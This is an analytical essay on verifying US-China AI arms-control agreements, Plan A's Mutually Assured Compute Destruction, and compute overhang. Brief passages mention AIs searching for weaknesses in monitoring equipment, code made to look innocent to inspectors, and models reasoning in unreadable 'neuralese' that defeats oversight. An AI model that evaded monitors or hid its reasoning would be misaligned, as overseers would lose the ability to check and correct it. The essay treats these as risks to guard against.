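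The great powers' arms negotiations between the world wars show that limits on some weapons are much easier to verify than limits on others. The Washington and London naval treaties limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see one under construction. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain did not want inspectors because they could have exposed its low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

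Foreign governments can watch a very large data centre being built, as they could a battleship, but the work its chips do is harder to identify from outside, like the output of an aircraft factory. States might therefore agree to limit the number of giant data centres and rely mostly on spies to check compliance, but they would need inspectors to tell a recursion from ordinary business. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have avoided this problem on land by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, though at a large cost to their economies. Abecassis's earlier red line involves a similar sacrifice. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) observes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to limit the valuable civilian ones.

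Combining inspections with threats can backfire, as it did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction while trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam's palaces and of the office responsible for both hiding the programmes and protecting him. It did so because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and could use what inspectors saw to organise a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

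In an AI standoff, each government would likewise ask to inspect data centres that it had prepared to sabotage. The threat of sabotage would make inspection more valuable to the government asking for it, but more dangerous to the one granting it. The danger depends on what inspectors look at. If states have already left their data centres exposed, as MAIM recommends, a list of their locations reveals little. But inspectors who could examine training code or security systems might steal a better algorithm or find a way to insert malware. Chip counts would therefore be easiest to agree on, followed by measurements of what the chips are doing, and access to the software would be hardest.

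### Did threats produce the treaties of 1972 and 1987?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 seems to support the idea that threats lead to agreements. In 1967 the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow and showed little interest in limiting them. In August 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved the Safeguard missile defence system, which President Nixon's supporters argued would give negotiators something to trade. Talks began that November. In May 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two missile defence sites, and an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years.

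According to John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. A government can thus accept a treaty while hoping to gain an advantage from it. This makes agreement between rivals less surprising, but each side will also look for ways to compete that the treaty still allows.

The threat of an American missile defence cannot fully explain the 1972 agreements, because an attempt in 1964 to freeze the number of missiles had failed. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made the difference. By 1972, each country could count the other's missile silos from space. The treaty relied on this kind of spying, which it called "national technical means", and both sides promised not to interfere with it. Neither had to admit inspectors. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's plan to start with espionage, but only for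 objects that spies can count.

The agreements also left a large gap by limiting launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries fitted several warheads to their missiles and added thousands of warheads during the following decade. An AI agreement that limited data centres but ignored algorithms would encourage the same kind of substitution.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a better test of whether a standoff can lead to a verified agreement, because it followed an explicit threat and included intrusive inspections. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles, which could reach most of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and offered to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles in the meantime. The Soviet Union refused the terms, and its negotiators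 walked out when the American missiles began arriving in November 1983.

Talks resumed in 1985, and in December 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Supporters of the deployment can fairly say that the Soviet Union would have had little reason to give up its missiles if NATO had had none to give up in return.

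Coe and Vaynman give more credit to a change in the inspections. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but concluded that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and industrial secrets. From 1986 it worked on a more limited scheme, with access to only one missile factory and a sensor at the exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders decided that their military had been using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

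Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985, as talks were resuming, probably helped too. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, on Vaynman's 2026 book, describes how leadership transitions and social unrest can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. New leaders may therefore save an agreement as well as abandon one.

The threat in 1983 seems to have made the later trade more valuable, but the treaty also depended on safer inspections and a new Soviet leader. Eight years passed between NATO's announcement and the signing, and at current rates of algorithmic progress an AI standoff might not have that long. The two treaties are also weaker evidence for MAIM than they first appear, because the threats of 1969 and 1979 were threats to build weapons, and neither government had to sabotage the other's factories to show that it was serious.

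### Why did the treaties end?

The ABM Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, lasted thirty years. The United States left it in June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, largely because President George W. Bush wanted defences against missiles from countries outside the treaty, such as North Korea.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States had detected the violation, but five years of complaints did not restore compliance. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The treaty ended in August 2019. An AI agreement would not work if a dispute over a suspected recursion could last five years.

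Even a treaty that both sides have found useful can end when their relationship worsens. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences credits arms treaties such as New START, along with agreements on aerial observation and conventional forces, with making the competition between East and West more stable and predictable. New START had some of the most detailed inspections of any treaty, but they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

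Throughout these years, the United States and Russia could still destroy each other. Mutual deterrence did not preserve the treaties, but it limited the damage when they ended in 2002 and 2019, because each side still had strong reasons not to start a nuclear war. Mutual AI deterrence might not provide the same protection. An AI agreement could last twenty years, a respectable span for arms control, and during that time cheaper computing and better algorithms could make sabotage much less effective. If the agreement then collapsed, there might be no standoff to return to. The standoff would therefore have to lead either to an agreement that can survive without the threat of sabotage or to a world that needs neither the agreement nor the threat.

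### How could inspectors check what AI chips are doing?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the available methods and interviewed 18 experts. They divide the problem into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that:

- the owner of a data centre has described its large AI projects accurately;
- those projects comply with the rules;
- the same chips are not doing other, undeclared work;
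- nobody has a large hidden data centre.

A cheater would look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching violations in three of the tasks but only a 40% chance in the fourth, a cheater would choose the fourth.

The survey groups the methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The table summarises them.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and main weakness |
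|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work that inspectors can check confidentially | Some versions already common; inspectors may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
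| Analog sensors | Power meters and other instruments estimate how much work the chips have done | Could fit existing chips; technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Usable soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable soon; some people can lie without detection |
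| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already in use; other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Alongside the sensors, the owner would declare what its chips had computed, and inspectors would rerun parts of that work on a small cluster that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the declaration would probably be accurate. The inspectors would then compare the total declared work with the data centre's power use to see whether the owner had left anything out. An owner might try to fool them with code designed to look innocent when rerun, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

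These devices could ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, as the sensor outside the Soviet missile factory did. Ideally, a device would examine the data inside the building and report only whether the owner had complied. Hendrycks's suggestion of an AI inspector is a more ambitious version of the same idea. But both sides would have to trust the device. China would worry that an American-made device was copying secrets, and the United States would worry that China had tampered with it. Having a neutral organisation run the inspections would not remove the problem, because a spy agency could infiltrate it, as the CIA did with the inspection teams in Iraq.

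Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in verification, and they outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Many of the devices do not exist yet or are untested against a capable opponent. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods, whereas governments have focused intensely on large-scale AI only since 2023.

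The three methods that states could use soonest, whistleblowers, interviews and spies, all depend on people. If each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance, and six such layers would have about a 98% chance. But the three are unlikely to be independent, because a government that kept a project to a small, loyal team would make all of them less useful. The technical layers would be most valuable against such a project.

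The survey is also limited to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because inspecting smaller projects would intrude on ordinary businesses and even consumers. This limit matters more each year. After two years of sixfold annual progress, the training run in the earlier example would fall below that scale. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might still verify some rules for smaller projects. Sensors probably could not, because a small violation would fall within their margin of error.

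### What might a treaty look like?

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any new training run of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the run in the earlier example. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of models that existed when the agreement began would have a separate limit of 10^23 operations, because many people already have copies of them.

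Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. At the 40% efficiency used earlier, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of 10^24 operations. Networked chips would count as one cluster, so nobody could avoid the limit just by spreading them among many buildings.

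Better algorithms would weaken these limits. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, within 2.6 to 4.2 years a capability that took 10^24 operations when the agreement began would take only 10^22, and so would need no approval. The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence. MIRI's researchers are uncomfortable with this, but fear that consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make the ban easier to check through interviews and intelligence gathering. But they warn that if AI could already automate much of AI research, states would also have to control how people used existing models, which would require more invasive inspection.

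In an emergency, the technical body could change the training limits, the size of permitted clusters and the boundaries of banned research, but any change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with only the United States and China, each with a veto. The veto would protect both from an overzealous official, but it would also let either keep an outdated limit in place by refusing to tighten it. The limits might need to fall every year, and the two governments would have to agree each time. They could avoid this by having the limits fall automatically unless both agreed to stop, although limits that fell too fast would ban harmless work.

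Inspectors approving a larger run would see its code and data under supervision but could not take copies. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that states will resist this kind of access most. Another rule, limiting such runs to methods on an approved list, would make the access easier to accept, because the code should contain fewer secrets than that of a company competing at the frontier. The training data could still be sensitive, and the rule would not protect what companies had learned before the agreement.

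The draft agreement would leave the threat of sabotage in place and encourage the United States and China to keep gathering their own intelligence. If a state broke the rules openly, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could go on to disrupt a dangerous project. They would also have a formal process for settling disputes before anyone attacked. Compared with a standoff alone, the agreement would give states clearer limits, better evidence and more time, with an attack remaining the last resort. If sabotage stopped working, the agreement would still make cheating harder to hide, but it would be less able to stop a state that cheated openly.

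MIRI's researchers thought in November 2025 that their proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but that later advances in AI could make it less effective. They admitted that the political will did not exist. They also listed the agreement's drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI and of the American lead in the technology. They suggested introducing it in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and transparency.

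### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

The US and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to any inspections. After Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, officials planned a meeting for September. It would be the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

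Xi visited Washington later that month. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Axios reported that the United States had also announced a continuing dialogue on AI. The American written record is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which gives only the US government's account and does not bind China.

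The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced more promises but less in writing. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The article also says that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

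The leaders' most specific promise was a spoken one, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the day after the meeting that they had agreed to this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if the promise were put in writing, it would restrict how armed forces use AI but leave companies free to build more capable systems.

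On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the text his office released, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks could matter most for a standoff, depending on who carried them out and whether the inspectors could enter data centres. Other countries have yet to accept the proposal.

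These contacts are weak evidence on whether MAIM leads to inspection, because neither government has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI. They also show little demand for verification so far. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the technical problems of enforcing a deal matter only once both sides are seriously open to one, and it does not find that openness in today's nuclear diplomacy. The same may be true of AI, although engineers could build and test inspection devices before governments want them. In MIRI's staged plan, an incident channel might count as an early confidence-building measure. A shared register of large chip clusters would go further, because each government could check the other's entries against its own satellite photographs.

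## Does waiting make a later breakdown worse?

Even a verified agreement can fail, and by then countries may have far more chips than when they signed it. They may also know better methods that the agreement had kept them from using. This unused capacity, called an overhang, would let a new race to superintelligence run much faster than the old one. A pause that ended in such a race could leave the world in more danger than no pause.

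Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China slowdown, is the most detailed attempt to deal with this problem. It also backs the agreement with a threat of destruction, so it shows how deterrence and verification might work together.

### How Plan A would work

Plan A, written by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others (Axios, *First look*, 2026), is the AI Futures Project's recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, companies would have reached superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

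Under the plan described in *Introducing Plan A*, governments would first gain time by banning intelligence recursion while letting AI research continue at something closer to its historical pace. Companies would stop new training runs for about six months in 2029 while engineers set up monitoring. Both countries would then raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. They would pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, until researchers knew how to go further safely.

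Companies would also have to publish their research. Logs from the data centres that train AI would go online in real time, although customers' conversations would stay private. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal and supports this openness because people could learn which research was dangerous and stop it.

The next principle is to spread AI widely. With no recursion under way and the best methods public, companies in several countries could catch up with the leaders, so no single government or company would control all the most capable AI. Each country would supervise its own companies and watch how the others supervised theirs, with no global regulator.

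These measures would create an overhang, so the last principle is to keep progress reversible. If the deal failed, countries would lose the chips they had added since it began, leaving them with roughly the computing power they had before.

### How fast the overhang grows

Plan A slows algorithmic progress but lets compute keep growing. Forethought compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with buildings of dry tinder. In Plan A's projections, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. Growth continues at that pace for one more year and then slows, adding almost another factor of 100 by 2040.

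Forethought takes from the AI Futures Project an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make a recursion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of *C*, the recursion therefore speeds up by a factor of

5^(log₁₀ *C*).

A 100-fold increase in compute is two tenfold steps, each making a recursion 5 times as fast, so a recursion in 2033 would run 25 times as fast. One that would have taken a year would take about 15 days. By 2040 compute would have grown 10,000-fold, or four tenfold steps, so the recursion would run 625 times as fast and finish in about 14 hours. In the early 2030s, each year of delay would cut the length of a later recursion to about a third.

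Banned algorithms would make a later breakdown more dangerous. Under Plan A, companies could keep discovering new algorithms but would have to publish them, and the participating countries would decide which were too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. Over the decade, more companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to attempt a fast recursion.

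The overhang would make the deal harder to maintain and its collapse more dangerous. If a rival could reach superintelligence in a week, a government that suspected cheating would have little time to investigate and a strong reason to act first.

### Would more chips speed things up that much?

Kokotajlo has given a lower estimate than the one Forethought uses for how much extra compute speeds up research. In August 2026 he told Lawfare that ten times the compute might make research three times as fast, and that 100 times the compute might make it about ten times as fast. A few days earlier, he suggested to 80,000 Hours that a recursion that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033, which fits that estimate.

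Tadepalli's model of AI research gives reasons for both a lower and a higher estimate. If the number of researchers stays the same, ten times the compute makes research 2.8 times as fast. If the researchers are AIs, ten times the chips can also run ten times as many of them, and research becomes ten times as fast. The table shows how long a one-year recursion would take under each assumption.

| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute | Recursion in 2033 | Recursion in 2040 |
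|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 47 days | 6 days |
| Threefold | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| Fivefold | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Tenfold | 3.7 days | 53 minutes |

The shortest times in the table are hard to believe, because some steps take a while however many chips are available. Each update in a training run builds on the one before, and researchers must wait for one experiment to finish before they can design the next. These delays would matter most once everything else had become fast, so the 2040 column is less reliable than the 2033 one. Nobody knows how long a recursion would take today. The table assumes one year, and all its times scale with that assumption.

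The calculation also leaves out two things that would shorten a later recursion. By 2033 the permitted AI would be more capable than in 2029, so it would have less far to go, and the banned methods would be ready to use.

Even at threefold, if a deal failed in 2033, governments would have about six weeks to respond to something that might once have taken a year. The exact multiple matters more for how quickly they would have to catch a cheater, which could range from hours to weeks.

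### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

Plan A addresses the overhang through Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), under which each country could destroy the other's new data centres. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

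Kokotajlo wants both methods because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A government might find a secret way to keep its chips running without the messages, but it would still struggle to defend a building on its rival's border. If the deal collapsed, he expects the owners to wreck their own chips before the rival could capture them. Wrecking them would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres near Washington. He told Lawfare that Plan A could go ahead without MACD but would be riskier.

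Canadians might not want to host a rival power's most valuable machines. Kokotajlo doesn't insist on Canada or Mongolia, and he expects other countries to volunteer in return for money, part ownership or a say in how AI develops. But hosting the data centres would also let a country wreck them itself, so the US and China would have another government to worry about.

Each country would keep some chips in a reserve that MACD did not threaten. According to Forethought, these reserves would match countries' shares of compute before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. If the deal collapsed, the balance between countries would therefore be much the same as before it.

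MACD is a narrower and more formal version of MAIM. Under MAIM, states attack a dangerous project with whatever methods they have. Under MACD, they agree in advance on what each can destroy and how, which should make the attack quicker and less likely to spread. But MACD also requires each government to put a large and growing part of its economy where its main rival can attack it.

### Could a rival catch a breach in time?

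For MACD to work, a government would first have to notice that its rival had started a recursion. If a recursion took 15 days, a country could start after one monthly inspection and finish before the next. Kokotajlo argued for live public logs partly for this reason, although some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. A small group of auditors might also mistake a dangerous experiment for harmless safety research, whereas public logs would let rival companies and researchers everywhere look for problems.

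The logs would help only if they were accurate. Forethought worries that a government could tamper with the monitoring equipment, especially if it had millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses. Forethought suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work. That would be awkward, because the people who protect the equipment need to study the same weaknesses.

A government planning a breach could disable the shutdown mechanism in advance and fly in troops to hold its data centres for a few days. The rival would then have to destroy the chips before the recursive self-improvement finished. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres and from the countries that host them. This would be harder to arrange for several countries at once, for the same reasons that latecomers are a problem in any standoff.

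A late response might achieve little even if it destroyed every chip, because the cheating government could have copied its new models and ideas to hidden sites during the recursion. It would then have a head start in the race to rebuild. Plan A would restrict how much data could leave a data centre, so that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, according to *Introducing Plan A*. But a better algorithm takes far less data to describe, and a researcher could remember it.

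### Why a government might choose not to act

Forethought is most concerned that a government would detect a breach in time and still decide not to respond. The threat in MACD works differently from the one in nuclear deterrence, although the name suggests a parallel. The United States refrains from firing nuclear weapons at Russia because it expects Russia to fire back. China would likewise refrain from destroying America's data centres, even if the United States were breaking the deal, because the United States would then destroy China's.

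Plan A needs that fear to give way when someone starts a recursion. A government would have to accept a certain and immediate loss in order to avoid a larger but uncertain one. It should act only if

*p* × *D* > *C*,

where *p* is the extra chance of disaster if it does nothing, *D* is how bad the disaster would be, and *C* is the cost of losing its own data centres. Suppose a government puts *D* at 100. If losing its data centres would cost 10, it should act when *p* is above 10%. If AI has become so important that the cost is 60, *p* must be above 60%.

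Carrying out the threat would do more damage every year as more of the economy depended on AI. A country that lost only its data centres could soon replace the chips using its remaining chip factories and robots, so Plan A would put those in special zones that the rival could destroy too. Forethought estimates that carrying out the threat would then wipe out most of the physical economy. It points to Nvidia's lobbying against American export controls as a mild preview of the resistance a government would face. The threat would therefore become less credible as the recursion it was meant to stop became faster.

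China would have an additional reason to hesitate. In 2040 it would have somewhat more than half as much working compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both countries lost everything except their reserves. Carrying out its threat would slow a dangerous recursion but leave China further behind in any race that followed. The United States would extend its lead, so its threat seems more believable.

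Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge, and he thinks it should be. If destroying data centres were cheap, governments might threaten to do it over tariffs. He wants them to act only against something they fear more than losing their own economies, and to settle other disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He imagines a new American president who supports AI and starts a recursion after real progress on alignment. Other governments are uneasy, but not frightened enough to respond. Kokotajlo considers this risky but still much better than today's race, because the other governments would have had years to study the technology and would have judged the danger fairly small.

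This defence works only if governments judge the danger well, and Kokotajlo thinks this is where Plan A is most likely to fail. If American regulators believed a flawed safety argument, Chinese regulators reading the same public evidence might believe it too, and China would have no reason to act. MACD therefore offers some protection, but only against a recursion that rivals fear.

Forethought mentions the drastic option of making the threat believable by letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without human approval. Nobody could then back down, but a false alarm might ruin two economies before anyone could check it. Governments would also have to trust AI with an enormous decision during a slowdown meant to give them time to learn whether they could trust it.

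### Who decides what the deal forbids?

A critic of the AI Futures Project calls Plan A only half a deal. The plan describes in detail how countries would watch and destroy each other's chips, but includes very little about how they would decide what to allow. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

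The critic objects that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with rules, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes was meant to do. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would resolve an argument, and the critic asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". But it would be hard to agree on a better procedure, because a vote between only two members cannot settle a dispute, and neither country would want to give others the deciding vote.

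A lack of clear warning signs makes this worse. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other can detect it, but a dangerous AI experiment might be visible only to experts, who often disagree. Leaders might therefore expect the other side to use MACD for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China could use it if its economy depended less on AI than America's, or an unstable American president could use it on impulse. The reserves would also tempt the United States to use a doubtful alarm to turn a narrow lead over China into a tenfold one.

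Kokotajlo replied that the authors had argued about how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks open research and MACD would improve on the present even if countries had to settle each dispute as it came up. That may be true, but it does not answer the worry that governments would refuse to sign. It might help to ban new methods by default until both countries approved them. A disagreement would then delay progress without forcing anyone to threaten destruction. But both countries would lose some useful AI, and either could block a method just to gain an advantage elsewhere.

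### Should the chips or the software advance?

Plan A acknowledges the overhang but still lets compute grow, mainly because it treats larger models as safer than new kinds of models. Kokotajlo suspects that most of the risk of misalignment comes from changes in how AI works, which can defeat the methods researchers use to control it. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can check it. More efficient designs might reason in long strings of numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. If readable reasoning took ten times as much compute, countries whose compute grew fivefold a year would have enough extra compute to make up the difference after about a year and a half.

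Chips are also easier to keep from covert projects than ideas are. Inspectors can guard a data centre and a rival can destroy it, but neither can remove an algorithm that people already know.

Forethought leans towards doing the opposite, at least at first. Countries would ban new AI chips and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then failed, a government that wanted 100 times as many chips would have to build them first. Researchers would have less compute to spend on safe but inefficient methods, and would have to work out sooner how to align systems that use neuralese. But they would probably have to solve that alignment problem eventually under Plan A too.

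The order matters because one choice is easier to reverse. A country that had frozen its number of chips could start building more if new software proved too hard to control, although this would take time. It would be harder to destroy millions of existing chips if MACD proved unreliable, because their owners would fight to keep them. Nobody yet knows whether MACD would work or how well countries could stop software from leaking, so Forethought prefers to start with the freeze, which leaves both options open.

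Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a very reasonable alternative and he would be happy with it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who had worked on the scenario, supports a similar plan and thinks heavy limits on compute alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. The 15-year figure matches the earlier estimate for a hundredfold margin with research compute frozen, and would shrink in the same way if AI researchers sped up the work.

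A freeze would keep added chips from making a later recursion faster, but it would not make the recursion slower than it would have been before the deal. Covert projects would also benefit more, since better software would let them do more with their hidden chips. The freeze therefore looks better to someone who doubts governments would ever carry out MACD, and Plan A looks better to someone who worries more about hidden projects.

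MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would go further than either plan. It aims to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers can develop it safely. It would also ban research into better methods, so fewer unused ones should accumulate. Kokotajlo worries that a covert project would keep advancing while everyone else stopped. Under Plan A, the open projects could speed up enough to stay ahead of a covert one.

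### When is a failed pause worse than none?

Kokotajlo thinks that if Plan A failed, the world would be "at least not worse" off than without a deal. Scientists would understand AI better, and more people would take its dangers seriously. He also expects countries to destroy the new compute in most such cases. If they did not, the recursion would last weeks instead of a year, and researchers would have only that long to apply what they had already learned.

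Even if MACD worked perfectly, it would not fully restore the earlier situation, because published methods would still be known. If the banned methods made each chip as useful as ten chips were before the deal, a recursion on the reserve chips alone would take about ten weeks instead of a year, by Forethought's fivefold rule.

Whether the pause was worth it depends on how dangerous the original race would have been. Write *f* for the chance that the deal fails, and *h*, *b* and *n* for the chances of a good outcome if it holds, if it breaks down, and if nobody pauses at all. The pause improves the odds when

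(1 − *f*) × *h* + *f* × *b* > *n*.

One of Plan A's authors puts the chance of a great future at 20% without a slowdown and 95% after a well-run Plan A lasting ten years. By these estimates, a deal with a 50% chance of failing is worth trying even if failure means certain disaster, because the overall chance of a great future would be 47.5% instead of 20%.

Someone more optimistic about the race would reach a different answer. Forethought considers a case in which the risk of extinction is only 10% without a deal, because a shortage of compute would prevent a rapid recursion. If a successful pause would lower the risk to 2%, and the chance of failure is the same 50%, the pause is worthwhile only if a failed deal still leaves at least an 82% chance of a good outcome. That could be hard if the extra chips allowed a rapid recursion that would not otherwise have happened.

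Some governments would also care about who won the later race. Under the fivefold rule, a country with a tenth of America's compute would take five times as long as the United States to complete a recursion. In 2040, China's larger share would let it finish in about one and a half times as long as the United States, if both used the same published methods. Forethought fears that a breakdown without MACD could leave China dominant and perhaps lead to a global dictatorship, though it thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of this outcome. The Chinese government would see the narrower gap as protection against American dominance.

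How countries use a pause can matter as much as its length. The Plan A author who gave the 95% estimate puts the chance of a great future at only 50% after ten years of crude limits on compute that make no exception for safety research. He thinks even this is probably better than nothing, but that a badly run pause could do harm by wasting political support and letting chips accumulate. The tabletop exercises in which a new American administration abandoned the limits had pauses of this kind.

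A standoff without a deal would offer even less protection. Companies could keep adding chips, and no treaty would send those chips abroad or make them depend on a rival's permission. If compute grew fivefold a year, as it does early in Plan A, a standoff that failed after three years would leave the same overhang, and governments would have only ordinary sabotage to remove it. The worst case would be a standoff that lasted long enough for chips to pile up but ended before states had made superintelligence safer or found a way to do without the threat.

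## What has to be achieved before the standoff can safely end?

States could safely lift the threat of sabotage if nobody would then build a disastrous AI. Several achievements would each remove part of that danger. Developers might learn to make AI that reliably does what it should, or defences might become good enough to withstand misuse. Verified limits might hold without any threat behind them, or states might agree on a legitimate way to decide when to go further.

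| Achievement | What it would remove | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable alignment | Loss of control, for developers who use the method | Domination by whoever owns the AI, misuse, careless developers |
| Defences against misuse | Many attacks by criminals, terrorists and weak states | Superintelligence that is hostile or serves one state |
| Lasting verified limits | Loss of control and domination, while the limits hold | Covert projects, better algorithms, dangers unrelated to superintelligence |
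| A legitimate way to decide | A sudden dash by one state, risks that others never accepted | Mistaken approval, states that ignore the decision |

### AI that reliably does what it should

A state that could be sure how its superintelligence would behave would no longer risk disempowering everyone by accident. The more developers rely on a method for controlling superintelligence, the more reliable it must be. If ten projects each had a 98% chance of keeping control of the superintelligence they built, all ten would succeed only about 82% of the time. At 99.9% each, the figure would be about 99%. These figures hold only if the failures are independent and an early, well-behaved system doesn't help contain a later one. Still, a method that only one careful company used would not be enough, and a careless developer might skip it if it took much time or compute.

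Aligning superintelligence may not be enough to end the standoff safely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the view that people should work only on alignment now and leave other problems until superintelligence can help. But an aligned AI would do what someone wanted, and if that someone were a single government, its rivals would still face the superintelligence under another state's control that they had feared.

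Solving alignment could even make the standoff harder to maintain. Fear of losing control of a superintelligence is one of the best reasons a leading state has to wait. A breakthrough would remove that reason, but a rival would still have strong reasons to attack. States would therefore need to settle who controls the first superintelligence by the time they know how to align it.

### Defences, limits and a way to decide

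Better defences would help most against groups that deterrence barely affects. If companies fixed software flaws faster and governments could produce vaccines quickly, a terrorist with last year's AI could do less harm. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in a personal capacity, thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe could plausibly rise a good deal as AI spreads the necessary skills, and that defences may not improve fast enough. Defences against superintelligence have the further problem that nobody can test them until it exists.

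A government that protects its networks from criminals also makes its AI projects harder for rivals to sabotage. Carlsmith thinks a standoff like MAIM looks dangerously unstable, partly because it depends on countries being unable to develop effective defences against sabotage.

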